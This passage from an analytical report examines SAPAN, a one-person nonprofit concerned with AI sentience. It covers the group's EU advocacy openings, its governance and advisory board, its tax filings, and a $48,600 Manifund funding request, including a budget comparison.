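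The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models offers a more direct opening because it already mentions "risk to non-human welfare". The phrase might refer only to animals, and the Fund acknowledges that nobody has defined what it means in practice. The Fund wants to commission welfare criteria that officials could measure, but researchers would first have to agree on what to measure in a system that may feel nothing.

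The other two openings are AI training and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Article 4 of the Act, as adopted, requires companies that provide or use AI to make sure their staff understand it well enough, and the Fund would like this training to include material on consciousness. The Omnibus as proposed would instead require governments and the Commission to encourage such training, so companies would have less need for a course. The post describes the Omnibus as still before Parliament and as another chance to raise AI welfare, though that chance ends once the amendments pass.

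Some of this work could have stayed with the charity. The US limit applies to attempts to influence legislation, which usually don't include writing a training module or advising a scientific panel. The Fund also suggests documenting psychological harm that health workers see in AI users, which is close to the Project's planned interviews with mental health professionals.

The campaign seems to have been at an early stage when the Fund wrote the post. In it, the Fund asks readers whether the plan is sound and seeks collaborators who know EU policy or speak major European languages, but mentions no partner organization or earlier submission to an EU body.

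## Who runs the organization and who pays for it

Rost is the only person known to work for the charity. On Manifund, he says he serves as executive director part-time alongside his primary career and has been unpaid since the founding. *Mapping the Field of Artificial Consciousness*, a directory from PRISM, a UK charity that studies the implications of conscious machines, lists him as SAPAN's only staff member. For most of the other nonprofits, the directory links to a longer staff page.

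In his forum comment, Rost said one reason for his commitment is that he is a foster parent to young children who have experienced abuse and neglect. He wrote that this taught him to protect first, because someone who can't speak up for themselves can't wait for complete information. The comparison explains his motivation better than it supports his argument, since nobody doubts that a neglected child can suffer.

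Rost writes that donated labor built everything the organization has, but he doesn't say how much of that labor was his own. The only known volunteer openings are at the Action Fund. Besides writers, the Fund has advertised for students to watch legislative committees in assigned states, programmers to maintain its bill-tracking tools and organizers to run call campaigns when a bill advances. It is unclear whether the Fund filled these roles, and any volunteers in them would be working for the Fund rather than the charity.

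It isn't clear whether Rost also runs the Fund. The Regulatory Review calls him executive director of "The Harder Problem", which could refer to either body. If he runs both, he will have to record his hours for each separately, because he says the grant he is seeking would pay only for the charity.

### The governing board and the science advisers

A charity's board is legally responsible for it. The directors approve the budget, set the executive director's pay and can replace him. If Rost incorporated SAPAN in Oregon, as its address suggests, state law requires at least three directors. He names none in his funding request, although most of the money would go to him. Good practice is for directors with no stake in the decision to approve a founder's pay after comparing it with pay at similar organizations. Donors can't tell from the request whether that happened.

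The Science Advisory Board has none of these powers. It has 12 members, whom Rost describes as researchers from leading institutions in consciousness science, AI ethics and animal welfare. The funding request doesn't name them, but in his forum comment Rost named one, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who directs New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy.

Sebo's *curriculum vitae* (2026) doesn't mention the position. Its public service section lists current roles, including ones at Eleos AI and the Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience, and several former ones. Academics often leave out small commitments, so the omission doesn't contradict Rost. But the list includes even a mentoring role at Sentient Media, which suggests that Sebo's part in SAPAN was slight or informal.

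Rost describes only one task for the advisers, which is helping to review the index scores that language models produced. He doesn't say how many advisers took part or how many scores they changed, and he thanks no reviewers by name in the paper's acknowledgments. He writes that blind scoring by several raters will come "as the organization's expert network expands". But 12 advisers scoring five jurisdictions each could have covered nearly all 31 twice, so either they didn't have that much time to give or he didn't ask them.

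On Manifund, Rost writes that the board members' affiliation "signals expert validation that this gap needs filling." It is some evidence of that. Lending a name takes little time, but an organization that behaves badly can embarrass its advisers, so the members probably think the subject is serious and Rost is trustworthy. Their views may not represent the wider field, because Rost presumably approached people who were likely to agree, and he doesn't say how many declined. Sebo, for example, had argued for early preparation before SAPAN existed and co-authored three works that Rost's paper cites.

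Membership is also weak evidence that an adviser supports any particular project. An adviser could want better guidance for therapists and still distrust the index scores or oppose the Action Fund's lobbying. Most of the experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* opposed legislation for now, and some of Rost's advisers may agree with them. Publishing the 12 names would let donors and reporters ask the advisers which projects they support.

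### Donors and tax filings

According to Cause IQ, SAPAN files Form 990-N, a short electronic form for organizations whose gross receipts are normally $50,000 or less, and its latest filing is from December 2024. The form gives the charity's name, address and principal officer, but not its revenue, spending, assets, pay or directors' names. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of nonprofit tax returns, leaves out organizations that file this form.

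The limit in a charity's first year is $75,000, so SAPAN probably received no more than that in 2024. Cause IQ lists no filing for 2025. Oregon also requires most charities to send its Department of Justice an annual report that gives their revenue and lists their directors, so the state may have the missing figures and names.

Gross receipts don't include donated time, which was probably SAPAN's largest resource. If Rost had already been working the 15 hours a week he proposes in the funding request, his labor would have been worth about $70,000 a year at the rate he now asks for.

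The cash has come from what Rost calls "a modest pool of small donors", half of whom give monthly. He doesn't give the number of donors or the total they have given. The pay he requests for a director comes to $5,850 a month, which is equal to 234 monthly gifts of $25.

Rost declares no funding for the index paper, and no large grant to the organization is known. Other groups working on similar questions have received much more. Sebo's center at New York University, which also studies animal minds, received $5 million from The Navigation Fund and $1 million from Macroscopic Ventures in 2024. It received another $725,000 in four awards between January 1 and March 1, 2026. Rost's full request is less than 7% of that $725,000.

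Some of this money is open to applied work. Longview Philanthropy's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) invited proposals, due July 24, on the possible consciousness and legal position of AI systems and on how society might respond. The Project's guides seem to fit the last topic, though it is unclear whether Rost applied. He would have been competing with established research groups and would have had no usage figures for his materials.

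Relying on small donors helps SAPAN avoid conflicts of interest when it briefs reporters about AI companies. No AI company is known to have funded it, whereas Sebo lists a 2023 award of $198,200 from Anthropic for his program's work.

### The Manifund request

Rost asks for $48,600 to cover six months, rounded up to a funding goal of $49,000, and describes a smaller version for $25,000. The table compares the two. The director's pay in the smaller version is based on the assumption that the monthly rate stays the same.

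| | Full version | Minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $48,600 | $25,000 |
| Director's pay | $35,100 for 6 months | About $23,400 for 4 months |
| Research contractor | $10,000 | None |
| Travel | $2,000 | About $1,600 left for travel and operations together |
| Operations | $1,500 | Included in the line above |
| For journalists | 2026 media guide and one-page reference card | The same |
| For mental health professionals | Backgrounder informed by 15–20 interviews | Brief backgrounder from desk research |
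| For teachers | Three complete lessons | One lesson plan |
| Published interview findings | Yes | No |

The new media guide would add sections on companies' AI welfare research, lawsuits and policy proposals, along with two or three case studies. The reference card for reporters on deadline would list phrases to avoid, checks to make before publishing and experts to call. The backgrounder for clinicians would explain attachment to AI, grief over its loss and the debate about consciousness, without recommending treatment. The lessons would come with slides and handouts, and all the materials would be free.

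Rost's pay is 72% of the full budget. At 15 hours a week for 26 weeks, it comes to $90 an hour, or about $187,000 a year full-time. He calls this a standard rate for nonprofit consultants and well below what the private sector pays, but gives no comparison. That full-time equivalent would be a high salary at a charity this small, though consultants usually charge more per hour than employees earn because their rate also has to cover taxes, benefits and unpaid time between jobs. However, US tax rules generally treat a paid officer as an employee, in which case the charity would owe about $2,700 in payroll taxes on his pay. The budget doesn't include these taxes, which would exceed its whole allowance for operations.

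The contractor would conduct and summarize the interviews and help draft the backgrounder, working at least 100 hours at no more than $100 an hour. Rost had not yet found a contractor when he wrote the request, but his schedule puts all the interviews in the first two months. That leaves little time to hire someone and then recruit and interview 15 to 20 clinicians.

He names four ways the project could fail. Public interest in AI consciousness may fade. AI companies may prefer to explain their welfare research themselves, which would leave less for an intermediary to do. The materials may not meet clinicians' needs. And a part-time director may not keep up if demand rises sharply.

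Rost would address the third risk by doing the interviews first. The $25,000 version keeps the backgrounder but drops the interviews, which removes that safeguard. A donor who could cover only the minimum might do better to pay for the interviews and leave the media guide for later.

He doesn't list his own departure as a risk, although he is the only known worker and says that continuing indefinitely without pay "is not sustainable". He promises that if the project fails, he will leave the existing materials online, publish what he learned about demand, and either close the organization responsibly or carry on with volunteers. If demand holds up, he plans to seek larger institutional grants.

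It is not known whether anyone funded the request. The request is undated, but it mentions a presentation Rost gave in February 2026, so he finished writing it that month or later. A published summary of the interviews would be the clearest sign of full funding, because only the fully funded version includes one. A new media guide would be weaker evidence, since Rost might produce one unpaid, as he did in 2025.

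Even if the request succeeds, the charity's finances might not become much more visible. Once a charity is three years old, the $50,000 limit applies to its average receipts over three years, so one grant of this size probably wouldn't require it to file a fuller return showing its directors and their pay.

### Growth since 2024

PRISM's directory calls SAPAN the world's oldest nonprofit devoted to the rights and well-being of potentially sentient AI. This is true only if the category is defined narrowly. The directory also includes the Sentience Institute, which focuses on digital minds and on extending moral concern to new groups, and which already had Sebo on its advisory board in 2018.

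There is no sign that the organization's workforce has grown. No account of it, from its founding to 2026, names any worker other than Rost. It has twelve advisers, but without an earlier count, that number can't show growth. The one filing on record contains no revenue figure, so income can't show growth either. The split created a second organization with its own accounts, but Rost doesn't say that it brought in anyone new.

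SAPAN's published work began with a single comparison of governments. By June 2026, it had grown steadily to include an index with 186 category scores, guides for journalists and teachers, a paper and an article on state laws.

Some of this output is due to language models, which helped score the index and, as Rost discloses, copy-edit the paper. One person with a day job can now publish at a rate that would once have suggested a small staff, so a reporter or donor who judged the organization's size by its website could easily overestimate it.
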